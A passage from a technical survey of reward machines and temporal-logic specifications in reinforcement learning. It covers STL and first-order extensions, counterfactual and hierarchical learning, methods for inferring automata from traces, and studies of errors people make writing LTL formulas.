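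A finite machine cannot track the lowest value so far exactly, because that value can be any real number. The paper still defines the product using only the environment's state and the monitor's finite state, without the registers, so the reward is not Markovian. For example, if a pole is upright now, "always balanced" is worth 1 if the pole has never tilted and 0.5 if it once tilted halfway to the limit, but the product state can be the same in both cases. The paper's proof that a memoryless policy on this product is enough therefore fails. Adding the registers to the state fixes the proof but can make the product infinite.

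The researchers compared the monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of each episode, averaged over training. These are six of the results:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
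| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments. The exception was Frozen Lake, where distance to the goal is a poor guide because it ignores obstacles. The largest gain, in Acrobot, is hard to interpret because the quantitative specification also rewarded speed and gave the goal five times the weight. In cart-pole, where both monitors used the same formulas and weights, the gain was 2.4 percentage points.

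These gains come from denser feedback, which the designer obtains by changing the objective. A robot that never completes the task but always gets close enough to earn 0.9 now earns more on average than one that reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes no progress.

### Signals and deadlines

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) combines measured quantities with time limits. For example, a formula can require the temperature to fall below 80 degrees within 10 seconds. The formula's *robustness* is positive if the signal satisfies it by some margin and negative if the signal violates it. Two papers from 2026 use STL in reward machines in different ways.

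Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep a finite machine but trigger each transition when the robustness of an STL formula passes a threshold. Evaluating a formula can require past observations, so the states of the environment and the machine may not be enough to predict the next transition. They recommend short formulas for these triggers and suggest adding the formulas' robustness to the agent's observations.

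In their first experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. They trained it with PPO, a common method for training neural-network policies, five times with the machine and five times without. On a 12 × 12 grid, the mean reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without. On a 7 × 7 grid, it was 0.97 in both cases. But the machine both recorded the agent's progress and rewarded it for picking up the key, so the improvement on the larger grid could have come from memory, denser feedback or both. The experiment also does not test greater expressive power, because a three-state reward machine with ordinary propositions can describe the task.

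In another experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while moving first to region A and then to region B. It earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some policies kept collecting 2 per step instead of moving on to B, and scored about 800 in total. The researchers then added an STL formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track too long. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000.

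*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the whole formula into an automaton instead. For example, a formula might require that whenever a machine overheats, it cools down between 5 and 10 seconds later. Each time the machine overheats, the automaton starts another copy of itself with its own clock, and every copy has to succeed. The agent's memory is the list of active copies and their clock values. The product has infinitely many states because clock values are real numbers, and the list has no fixed maximum length because observations can come arbitrarily close together. The list can still be much smaller than a complete record of recent observations.

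Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the formula rather than its average robustness. These goals can conflict. A policy with a robustness of 0.1 on every trace always satisfies the formula, but has a lower average than a policy with a robustness of 1 on half its traces and −0.5 on the rest. To favour larger margins, they model random disturbances in the measurements, so that a signal that barely meets a condition counts as less likely to satisfy it.

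They show that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability one. This does not determine which policy is best when none can reach that return. STL also includes formulas without deadlines, such as "eventually goal", so the impossibility result for discounted rewards still applies. In simulations with long tasks, their method learned faster and satisfied the formulas more often than methods that used robustness as the reward.

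### Objects and data

A warehouse robot might have to pick up the object with ID H123, but only if it weighs less than 10 kilograms and the robot is within a certain distance of it. In LTLf, a programmer would have to write a labelling function that combines these checks into a proposition. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) puts the conditions directly into the formula. Its logic, LTLfMT, allows first-order statements about numbers, text or database entries in place of propositions, and a general-purpose solver checks whether they are true.

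The full logic can also compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next, for example to require that the robot's load never decreases. A finite machine cannot check this for arbitrary real numbers unless the environment's state already contains the previous value. Such comparisons can also make satisfiability undecidable, so Olivieri and colleagues identify a fragment in which each first-order condition can act as a single proposition and formulas compile to ordinary finite automata. The product with the environment may still be infinite, but only because the robot's position and other measurements are real numbers. Formulas in the fragment are easier to write and reuse than LTLf with a suitable labelling function, and they need no additional memory.

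Writing the conditions explicitly also helps with sparse rewards. If the robot delivers a box to the wrong place, the learner can replace the target coordinates in the formula with the place it reached and treat the episode as a success for that goal. This technique, *hindsight experience replay*, gives the agent more successful examples without changing the reward for the original goal. Adalat and Belardinelli warn, however, that it may bias the learner's value estimates. In continuous-control tasks with complex goals, Olivieri and colleagues got better results from counterfactual updates when they added hindsight experience replay.

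## Experiments in which the automaton is given to the learner

To learn on the product MDP, an agent only has to observe the machine's current state. But the designer also knows the machine's transitions and rewards, and can give them to the learner. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested whether this speeds up learning. Their baseline agent, which learned on the product in the ordinary way, already observed the machine's state, so any improvement had to come from knowing the transitions and rewards.

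### Counterfactual updates

Suppose a robot has to collect coffee, then mail, and take both to the office. The automaton has three states, *nothing*, *coffee* and *both*. It gives a reward of 1 and ends the task when the robot enters the office in state *both*. The robot uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and all values initially 0. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took halfway towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

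Early in training, the robot steps from the doorstep into the office with empty hands. Counterfactual updates use this one step three times, once for each machine state:

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nothing* (the real one) | *nothing* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *coffee* | *coffee* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *both* | task ends | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary learning on the product makes only the update in the top row, and that update changes no values. If the robot later steps from the corridor onto the doorstep, still carrying nothing, the value of that step in state *both* rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot is learning the way to the office before it has carried anything there. Once these values have spread back to the mail square, a step onto that square also raises the step's value in state *coffee*, because it would move the machine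 from *coffee* to *both*.

The two imagined updates are accurate because the robot's movements do not depend on the machine's state, and the machine determines what the reward would have been. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy. The updates require more computation, since there is one per machine state for each step in the environment.

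### Hierarchies and shaped rewards

Another method trains a separate policy, called an option, for each transition between machine states. One option fetches the coffee, another fetches the mail, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. An option receives a bonus as soon as it causes its transition, so it gets feedback before the robot completes the whole task.

However, each option finishes as quickly as it can, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The coffee option takes the robot to the nearer machine, so the delivery takes 15 steps instead of 9. More training does not correct this, and neither can the higher-level policy, because both machines cause the same transition and so belong to the same option.

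The remaining method, reward shaping, adds small rewards computed from the machine. An algorithm calculates a value v(u) for each machine state u, as if the learner could choose any label at every step. When the machine moves from u to u′, the learner receives an extra reward of v(u) − γv(u′).

For example, a machine might give a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and end the task early if the robot breaks a decoration. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the robot has coffee, 1 afterwards and 0 once the task has ended. The robot then receives an extra 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. It also receives an extra 0.9 for breaking a decoration before fetching coffee, but this does not favour breaking decorations, because the extra rewards have the same discounted sum on every trace. A robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in total, and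 one that delivers the coffee also collects 0.9, on top of its ordinary reward. The extra rewards therefore do not change which policies are optimal, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never does.

### Results from the office to the cheetah

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four simulated environments. The office is the grid described earlier. The craft world is a grid modelled on Minecraft, with tasks such as collecting wood and iron in either order and then using a factory. In the water world, the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The cheetah is a running robot, and the agent chooses the force on each of its six joints.

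| Environment | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 60 | Counterfactual updates reached the optimum; the hierarchy learned faster at first but settled on worse policies |
| Craft world, ten tasks | 60 | Similar, with a much larger lead over ordinary learning |
| Water world, ten tasks | 20 | Counterfactual updates did best |
| Cheetah, running laps | 20 | About 9 laps with counterfactual updates and 6 with the hierarchy |
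| Cheetah, reaching a distant point | 20 | The hierarchy did best |

In the lap task, the cheetah ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. With counterfactual updates, it learned to slow down before each turn. With the hierarchy, it reached each point at full speed and overshot, for the same reason that the coffee option picks the wrong machine. Ordinary learning on the product ran for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and still did no better than a random policy.

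In the office and craft worlds, shaping helped both ordinary learning and counterfactual updates but made hierarchical learning worse. It did not help in the continuous environments. Counterfactual updates had a smaller lead over ordinary learning when the agent learned one office task instead of four, so part of their advantage came from sharing experience between tasks.

The researchers designed the last cheetah task to suit the hierarchy. The cheetah had to reach a point F as soon as possible, and the machine changed state at four points along the way. The hierarchy learned to reach F in under 90 steps. With counterfactual updates, the cheetah took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable overall. But if the cheetah has to pass the other four points to get to F, a machine without the extra states would give the same rewards, and the hierarchy would lose its advantage. In that case, the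 extra states serve as hints about the route, which the hierarchy turned into bonuses, rather than as memory that the reward needs.

### Splitting the task by its transitions

Both methods did much worse in a comparison from 2026. *T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues) groups an automaton's transitions by the propositions they depend on. For example, all transitions that require touching a red ball form one sub-task with its own policy. The policies train in parallel, starting from situations in which other sub-tasks have ended. When a sub-task ends, its learner also counts the estimated value of the next sub-task. This addresses the short-sightedness of the options, because a policy for fetching coffee can now learn that the farther machine leaves the robot closer to the office.

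The researchers tested eight tasks, with automata of 5 to 26 states, and repeated each training run ten times. Their method had a success rate of 100% on every task. Q-learning for reward machines, a version of counterfactual updates with a separate network for each machine state, reached 100% on one task, 16% on another and 0% on the other six. The hierarchy of Toro Icarte and colleagues reached 40% on one task, 10% on another and 0% on the other six, including both cheetah tasks.

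Miao and colleagues attribute these failures to inaccurate experiences and rewards from counterfactual reasoning. This is doubtful, because counterfactual updates are exact whenever the environment moves independently of the automaton. The reward is a more likely factor. To make the comparison fair, Miao and colleagues trained every method with the shaped reward from their own work, which pays only when the automaton changes state. Ng and colleagues' guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies does not apply to this reward, because it requires adjusting the reward even when the automaton stays in the same state. The baselines might have done better with the rewards they were designed for.

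The tests that changed one part of the new method at a time are more informative. Assigning transitions to sub-tasks at random, while keeping the number of sub-tasks the same, made the agent learn more slowly. Performance also fell on all the tasks when each sub-task was learned without using the value of the next. The method's performance therefore depends on both how it divides the automaton and whether it passes values between sub-tasks.

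### Rankings instead of rewards

A designer who gives the learner an automaton still has to choose numbers for its rewards. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton to rank traces instead. A trace's score rises with the number of subgoals it completes in the right order and falls with the distance from its last state to the next subgoal. With weights of 10 per subgoal and 1 per square, a trace that completes two subgoals and ends 4 squares from the next one scores 16, which ranks it above a trace that completes one subgoal and ends 1 square from the next, with a score of 9. The method then trains a model on these rankings to assign a reward to each step on the product, so that higher-ranked traces earn more in total. An ordinary algorithm learns a policy from that reward. In the "dynamic" version, the agent repeats the process with traces from its improved policy.

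The experiments used six simulated environments, including a dungeon where the agent needs a key, a sword and a shield before it can defeat a dragon. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the four grid environments, and both versions were competitive in the other two. In a mountain-driving task and a warehouse task, both versions beat all the baselines, which included a reward machine and a hand-written reward.

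These results do not show that rankings are better than rewards, because the ranking method also had denser feedback. Its score uses the distance to the next subgoal, which the reward machine's reward does not include. The reward-machine baseline was ordinary Q-learning on the product, without counterfactual updates. It is also unclear which rewards the baseline received, because the main text describes +1 for each correct transition, while the appendix gives +5, plus +10 for finishing and a penalty for attempting subgoals out of order.

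A more basic difficulty is that rankings of single traces cannot determine which policy is best when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three traces are worth 0, 1 and 1.5 to the designer. A policy that produces the worst or the best trace with equal probability is worth 0.75 on average, less than a policy that always produces the middle one. If the best trace is worth 10 instead, the ranking of the traces is unchanged, but the first policy is now worth 5 and is better than the second. Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy, but they assume that the learned returns are already close to the true ones on most traces.

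### Combining skills without further training

All of these learners start again, or nearly so, when the designer writes a new formula. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) instead trains one skill for each proposition and combines the skills afterwards. The agent takes the smaller of two skills' values for "and" and the larger for "or". It can then go to a button outside the blue region even if it has only practised going to buttons and to blue regions. Given a new task, the agent chooses the next transition by planning on the reward machine alone, then combines the skills that this transition requires.

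In the office grid, the researchers trained 11 skills for 100,000 steps and used them for every task. They gave each baseline 400,000 steps per experiment and ran everything 60 times. The combined skills were close to optimal from the start, and Q-learning improved them where they fell short. In the longest task, the robot had to deliver all the mail, then bring coffee as long as people were in the office, then patrol four rooms. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely on this task and counterfactual updates did not solve it in practice, but the option hierarchy did. When the reward is far enough away, splitting up a task can evidently help more than reusing each step.

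Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined skills complete every task that can be completed, though not necessarily by the shortest route. The guarantee requires that the agent can trigger every transition in the machine from every state of the environment. A door that locks behind the robot would break this condition. They also assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

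### Policies that follow unseen formulas

Later methods train a single neural network that takes the task as an input. In *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), the input is a sequence of steps, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The agent trains on random sequences, starting with short ones, and receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid. For a new LTL formula, a program builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists the paths that lead to an accepting loop. Each path is a sequence of the same form as those used in training. The agent follows the path with the highest estimated value and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

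Jackermeier and Abate tested their method on 16 complex formulas that can be satisfied in finite time, with five training runs. Its success rate was between 86% and 100%. The earlier method LTL2Action, which reads the formula itself instead of an automaton, scored between 7% and 100%. GCRL-LTL, another earlier method, which trains a policy for each proposition and searches the automaton for a route, scored between 0% and 100%.

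DeepLTL discounts every step to encourage the agent to be quick as well as successful. The paper accepts that this may make the satisfaction probability slightly lower than the best possible, but the loss can be large if the safest route is slow.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), a successor to DeepLTL, replaces long lists of labels with short logical formulas. If the agent may reach {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} or {a, b, d}, the network receives the formula "a and not c". To test whether this helps with new combinations, the researchers trained agents on conditions with at most two propositions joined by "and", then tested them on conditions with three. Over ten training runs, the new method succeeded 77% to 97% of the time on six such tasks, while DeepLTL succeeded 4% to 78% of the time.

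The network also takes later steps of the sequence into account. One experiment tested this with a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones. When the robot enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode. On three tasks where this matters, the new method succeeded at least 92% of the time and DeepLTL 78% to 89%. GenZ-LTL, which gives the network only the current subgoal, succeeded 49% to 65% of the time. On five simpler tasks in the same environment, GenZ-LTL was about as successful as the new method and needed fewer steps.

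GenZ-LTL looks far better in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark that Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, built to compare such methods. Guo also led the work on GenZ-LTL. These are the average success rates in a similar environment with coloured zones, where zones do not disappear:

| Method | Formulas like those in training | Other formulas |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% |
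| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% |

The two comparisons are compatible because the ranking of the methods depends on the environment. Treating one subgoal at a time makes learning easier, and it does little harm when reaching one goal does not affect the next. In both comparisons, the people who chose the environment had also designed the method that did best. The choice of environment less easily explains the drop from the left column to the right, because every method faced the same change. The drop suggests that a network trained on many formulas has not necessarily learned what a new formula means.

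For endless tasks, Guo and colleagues measured how often the robot entered a forbidden zone. In the coloured zones, it did so in 17% to 34% of runs with DeepLTL and in 4% or 5% with GenZ-LTL. Guo and colleagues also counted visits to accepting states, although it cannot be confirmed from a finite run that these visits will continue forever.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, where the labels usually come from the simulator. In *SpecRLBench*, for example, a program checks the robot's exact position against the boundaries of each zone. A physical robot would have to recognise the zones with its sensors. If it wrongly detected a forbidden zone once in 1,000 steps on average, the automaton would record a violation in about 39% of 500-step runs, even if the robot never went near the zone.

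## Experiments in which the automaton is inferred from traces

Every learner in the previous section started with an automaton that somebody had written or compiled. When no automaton is given, the agent sees only the rewards it receives along each trace. It can then search for an automaton that would have produced those rewards, learn on the product of the environment and that automaton, and revise the automaton when a new reward contradicts it.

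### A two-state machine from two traces

Suppose a robot has recorded two traces:

| Trace | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, coffee | 0, 0 |
| 2 | request, coffee, coffee | 0, 1, 0 |

A machine with one state gives the same reward every time it reads the same label. Coffee earned 0 in trace 1 but 1 in trace 2, so no one-state machine fits. With two states, A and B, and a start in A, the traces determine most of the machine:

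1. Trace 1 starts in A, so coffee earns 0 in A.
2. In trace 2, the coffee after the request earned 1. The machine was therefore not in A, so the request must have moved it to B, where coffee earns 1.
3. The next coffee earned 0, so the previous one must have moved the machine back to A.
4. The second coffee in trace 1 also earned 0, so the first one left the machine in A.

This is the two-state coffee machine from the beginning of the report, except that the effect of a second request in a row is unknown, because neither trace contains one. It might change nothing or cancel the first request. If the machine has only two states, the robot can find out which by trying "request, request, coffee". However, a three-state machine that rewards one coffee per request also fits both traces, so choosing the smallest machine is a guess that later traces may contradict.

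### Searching for the smallest machine

*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) infers the automaton by solving an integer program. The agent has no labelling function and reads raw transitions (s, a, s′), so the program must also determine which transitions matter. For a machine with K states, each step of each trace has a binary variable for every pair of machine states (i, j), equal to 1 if that step takes the machine from i to j. The constraints require every trace to start in the first state and every step to start where the previous one ended. The same transition from the same machine state must always lead to the same next machine state and earn the same reward.

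The search starts with K = 2 states and adds one whenever the program has no solution. Among the solutions for the smallest K, it picks one in which the fewest transitions change the machine's state. The agent then runs Q-learning on the product. If a reward contradicts the machine, the agent adds that trace to the program, solves it again and restarts Q-learning.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks in the office grid, with ten trials each:

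| Task | Machine states found | Traces in the program | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | about 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Mail to the office | 2 | about 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 3.2 on average | about 39 | 4,200 seconds |
| Patrol of four rooms | 4 | about 44 | 12,000 seconds |

The agent learned to perform optimally on all four. The program contains few traces because it includes only those that contradicted an earlier machine. The agent explored for 90,000 episodes before the researchers switched off its random actions.

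To save time, the experiments also assumed that a machine never returns to a state it has left. This suits the four tasks, but it means that a repeating task needs extra states. Even a machine for the two coffee traces above would need three states, because it could not go back from B to A.

Intermediate rewards make the search much easier. In one task, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, and its rewards depend on how long it cooked. The solver needed about 6 traces and 4 seconds when the agent received rewards at each stage, compared with about 22 traces and 1,103 seconds when it received only the total at the end. When washing-up was added to the task, the solver took 154 seconds with rewards at each stage, but with a single reward at the end it had found no stable solution after more than 100,000 seconds. An intermediate reward shows that two histories differ as soon as it arrives, so the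 solver does not have to identify what caused a difference in the final reward.

### Noisy rewards

These constraints assume that the same history always earns the same reward. If the robot records "request, coffee" twice and the coffee earns 0.95 the first time and 1.02 the second, no deterministic machine fits both traces. If the second trace had begun with an empty step, a machine could fit both by using a separate waiting state for each. But it would need more states as the robot recorded more traces, and those extra states would reflect only noise.

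*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, uses machines in which each transition outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. The designer supplies a bound on the noise, and a machine fits a trace if every reward is within this bound of its transition's mean. With a bound of 0.1, a mean of 0.985 fits the rewards for both coffees. Coffee without a request earns 0, which is more than 0.1 from that mean, so the machine still needs two states.

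When a trace contradicts the machine, the algorithm first tries to change the mean rewards without changing the transitions. If that fails, it searches for a new smallest machine. It then re-estimates the mean rewards from all recorded traces that fit the machine. The method converges to an optimal policy, provided the noise does not hide real differences between rewards. For example, it cannot reliably separate rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 from rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, although their means are 0.15 and 0.5.

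The main experiment used a mining task on a grid. The agent had to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the metal to a market where prices varied. The machine for this task has five states, including the terminal one. In ten runs per method, the new algorithm reached the optimal policy fastest. A simpler method that replayed each contradictory trace 20 times and averaged the rewards was slower, and ordinary inference kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task where the same trace rarely occurred twice, the averaging method got stuck collecting five samples per trace, while the new algorithm again found the optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

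### Asking for particular traces

An agent can try to produce informative traces instead of waiting for them. In L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, the learner asks a teacher whether the automaton should accept a particular sequence and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

L* uses the equivalence of histories described earlier, but tests it with only a short list of continuations. Suppose it has to learn a DFA that accepts a history if the last step earned a reward in the coffee task:

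1. At first, the list contains only the empty continuation. The empty history, "request" and "coffee" all end without a reward, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts nothing.
2. The teacher gives the counterexample "request, coffee". L* adds the continuation "coffee", which earns a reward after a request but not at the start. The history "request" therefore becomes a second state.
3. The history "request, coffee" itself ends in a reward, unlike the other two, so it becomes a third state.

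This automaton is correct. In general, the number of queries L* needs is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

In reinforcement learning, the agent must answer the questions by acting. In Gaon and Brafman's method, it repeats episodes until it happens to produce the requested sequence. To check a proposed automaton, it explores until it receives a reward that contradicts the automaton. They prove that this leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the underlying learning algorithm converges and keeps trying every action. The proof assumes that every requested sequence can occur, but some sequences are rare. If each move succeeds with probability 0.6, a sequence of ten moves takes about 165 attempts on average. Their program stops after a fixed number of attempts and records the sequence as unrewarded, which may be wrong.

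They compared L* with state merging, which starts from a tree of recorded traces and merges states that those traces do not distinguish. The first test had no environment state. The agent chose among several arms and, in one version, earned a reward for choosing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3, a sequence that takes a six-state DFA to recognise. The agent could choose any sequence of arms, and L* did much better over 4 million steps.

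The second test was a 5 × 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to pick, where moves went in the wrong direction 40% of the time. Each of the 11 runs lasted 25 million steps. When the agent was rewarded for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, L* built a large automaton that overfitted the map, and the agent made little progress. State merging, combined with a learning algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities, came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with about 2 million for an agent with the correct automaton. When the agent was rewarded for picking fruit after two moves to the right, L* found the best policy after about 10 million steps, while state merging ended with a worse one.

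*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of steps needed to answer a query by assuming that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A model checker can then compute the policy that produces a requested sequence in the fewest expected steps. The three test tasks took averages of 835, 6,060 and 850 queries. The second task was set in an office where the robot had to remember who had asked for mail and who for a doughnut. There, L* found a machine with two fewer states than the one the researchers had written, because two pairs of states were equivalent. The method earned far more reward than a deep Q-network, but that network received only counts of past observations, without their order.

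### Learning from preferences

L* normally needs exact answers to questions about single sequences. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces REMAP, an algorithm that replaces these questions with comparisons. Each answer states which of two sequences is better or that they are equal. REMAP's table contains variables instead of rewards. An answer of "equal" merges two variables, and any other answer adds an inequality. A solver then assigns each variable a value from a known list of possible rewards.

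Comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the rewards, as with the ranked traces in the previous section. REMAP gets the sizes when it checks proposed machines, because each counterexample comes with the correct reward. If the smallest correct machine has n states and there are k possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 checks.

The experiments covered 4 office tasks and 10 craft-world tasks, with 100 runs each. REMAP always found the correct machine when the teacher could check a proposed machine exactly. When the teacher checked it on random sequences instead, the probability of finding the correct machine approached 1 as the number of sequences increased. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the theory requires 369 sequences for the first check and 647 for the fifth. This error is measured over randomly sampled sequences, so a machine could easily pass the check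 while being wrong about a particular sequence. With four possible labels per step, a random ten-step sequence has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given one.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the correct machine. A person in that role would have to compare sequences consistently, by the reward at their last step rather than by how good they were overall. They would also have to find mistakes in a proposed machine and give the correct reward for each, which is much harder than choosing between two sequences.

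### Automata as neural networks

A third approach trains the automaton by gradient descent. The network stores a probability for each automaton state, and each label has a matrix of transition probabilities. Suppose coffee gives a reward of 1 in state B and 0 in state A, and a request currently moves the automaton from A to B with probability 0.6. The predicted reward for the coffee in "request, coffee" is then 0.6. The true reward is 1, so training raises the transition probability.

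The probabilities come from adjustable scores divided by a "temperature". Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature during training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 until the network behaves like an ordinary automaton.

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) used this method to learn random automata with 10 to 30 states from sequences labeled as accepted or rejected, without reinforcement learning. The method outperformed an exact search for the smallest automaton when the target had more than 20 states or when 1% of the training labels were wrong. A single wrong label can make an exact search add states to fit it, while gradient descent can leave a few examples misclassified.

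Applying this to rewards took longer. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) gave the agent the correct automaton and trained only the labelling function, using the rewards as evidence. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, September 2025) trained the automaton and the labelling function together. The agent saw either its coordinates on a grid or a 64 × 64 image. Unlike the integer program of Hyde and Santos, this method does not need a finite list of environment states. Giving the network 5 or 30 automaton states made little difference. In five runs per task, the agent generally earned more reward than agents with ordinary recurrent networks, especially on tasks with forbidden items.

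However, the researchers gave the network the correct number of labels, five. They also measured the reward earned during training, but a high reward does not show that the network has found the right automaton. In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) returned to a fixed, known automaton for their reinforcement learning experiments and left learning the automaton to future work.

### Different machines for the same experience

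Rens and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for its current machine will, with probability one, either earn the average reward the machine predicts or find a counterexample. But the machine may still be wrong about traces this policy never produces, including some that would earn more. To limit this risk, an expert can specify an average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the machine predicts less, the agent explores at random. In one task, the expert's value was 9 and the best possible average was 9.884, so the agent could have kept a policy that earned any average in between. If the expert's value is too high, the agent never stops looking for counterexamples.

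In the coffee-and-mail task of Hyde and Santos, the full machine needs four states to represent whether the agent has collected nothing, only coffee, only mail or both. In some trials, the agent found a smaller machine that recognised only one order of collection, and the agent still performed optimally. If a blocked corridor later made the other order faster, this machine would predict no reward for that order, and the agent would have to discover the reward by exploring.

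Corazza and colleagues prove that two different reward machines have the same optimal policies if their expected rewards agree at every step of every label sequence. For example, an agent that maximises expected reward has the same optimal policies whether the reward for coffee is exactly 1 or is drawn uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1.

When the agent also has to learn the labels, even complete data may not determine them. Suppose the task is to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, on a grid that also contains a gem and empty cells. Swapping the labels "pickaxe" and "door" changes no rewards. Of the 3,125 ways to map the five labels to one another, 24 preserve every reward in this task, including the correct mapping. Umili and colleagues found an average of 27.3 such mappings for tasks of this kind and 6 for tasks that also had forbidden items. The agent can complete the original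 task with any of these mappings, but if a designer reuses the labels for the instruction "go to the door", the agent may go to the pickaxe.

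## Studies of people and language models writing the specification

Compiling a formula into an automaton preserves the formula's meaning, including any mistake its author made. Many papers recommend temporal logic partly on the claim that people find its formulas easy to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) checked 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None had tested it on people other than the authors.

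### Writing and reading formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them noticed a mistake in a robotics talk's introduction to LTL that the speaker and the rest of the audience had missed. They asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL and short formulas into English. The sentences described simple things, such as three coloured lights turning on and off. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added questions about LTLf.

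| Group | People | Wrong formulas | Wrong English descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers who had used LTL, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students in the same logic course, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| Students in a course on LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| Students in a course on LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Researchers linked to an LTLf symposium, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
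| Engineering students with only a textbook, 2022 | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| Engineering students after one lecture, 2022 | 24 | 63% | 39% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. Some symposium participants may have rushed because they had only 15 minutes. Participants also had no solver to test their formulas. On the other hand, real tasks usually need longer formulas than these.

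In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the coffee robot, this gives "request → eventually coffee" instead of "always (request → eventually coffee)". The shorter formula applies only to a request at the first step, so the robot can satisfy it while ignoring every later request.

### Two mistakes on concrete traces

In another common mistake, several participants described "always (red → (next not red and next next red))" as "red blinks forever". An implication applies only when its condition is true, so a trace on which the red light never turns on also satisfies the formula. Some people similarly read "whenever x, then y next" as "x and y alternate forever", although the formula also allows a trace where y is true at every step and x is never true.

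The other example is the sentence "red is on exactly once". In the follow-up, 14 people translated it as "eventually (red and next always not red)". This formula describes the last time the light is on but does not rule out earlier times.

| Formula | Mistaken reading | Trace | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always (red → (next not red and next next red)) | red blinks forever | off forever | true | false |
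| the same, on finite traces | three steps are enough for a blink | red, off, red | false | true |
| eventually (red and next always not red) | red is on exactly once | red, off, red, then off forever | true | false |
| the same, on finite traces | red is on exactly once | off, red | false | true |

The finite traces fail because "next" requires another step to exist. Under LTLf, the blinking formula is false on every trace that contains red, since each red step needs another one two steps later and the last red step has none. If a designer used it as a reward formula, the agent would earn the reward only while it had never turned the light on.

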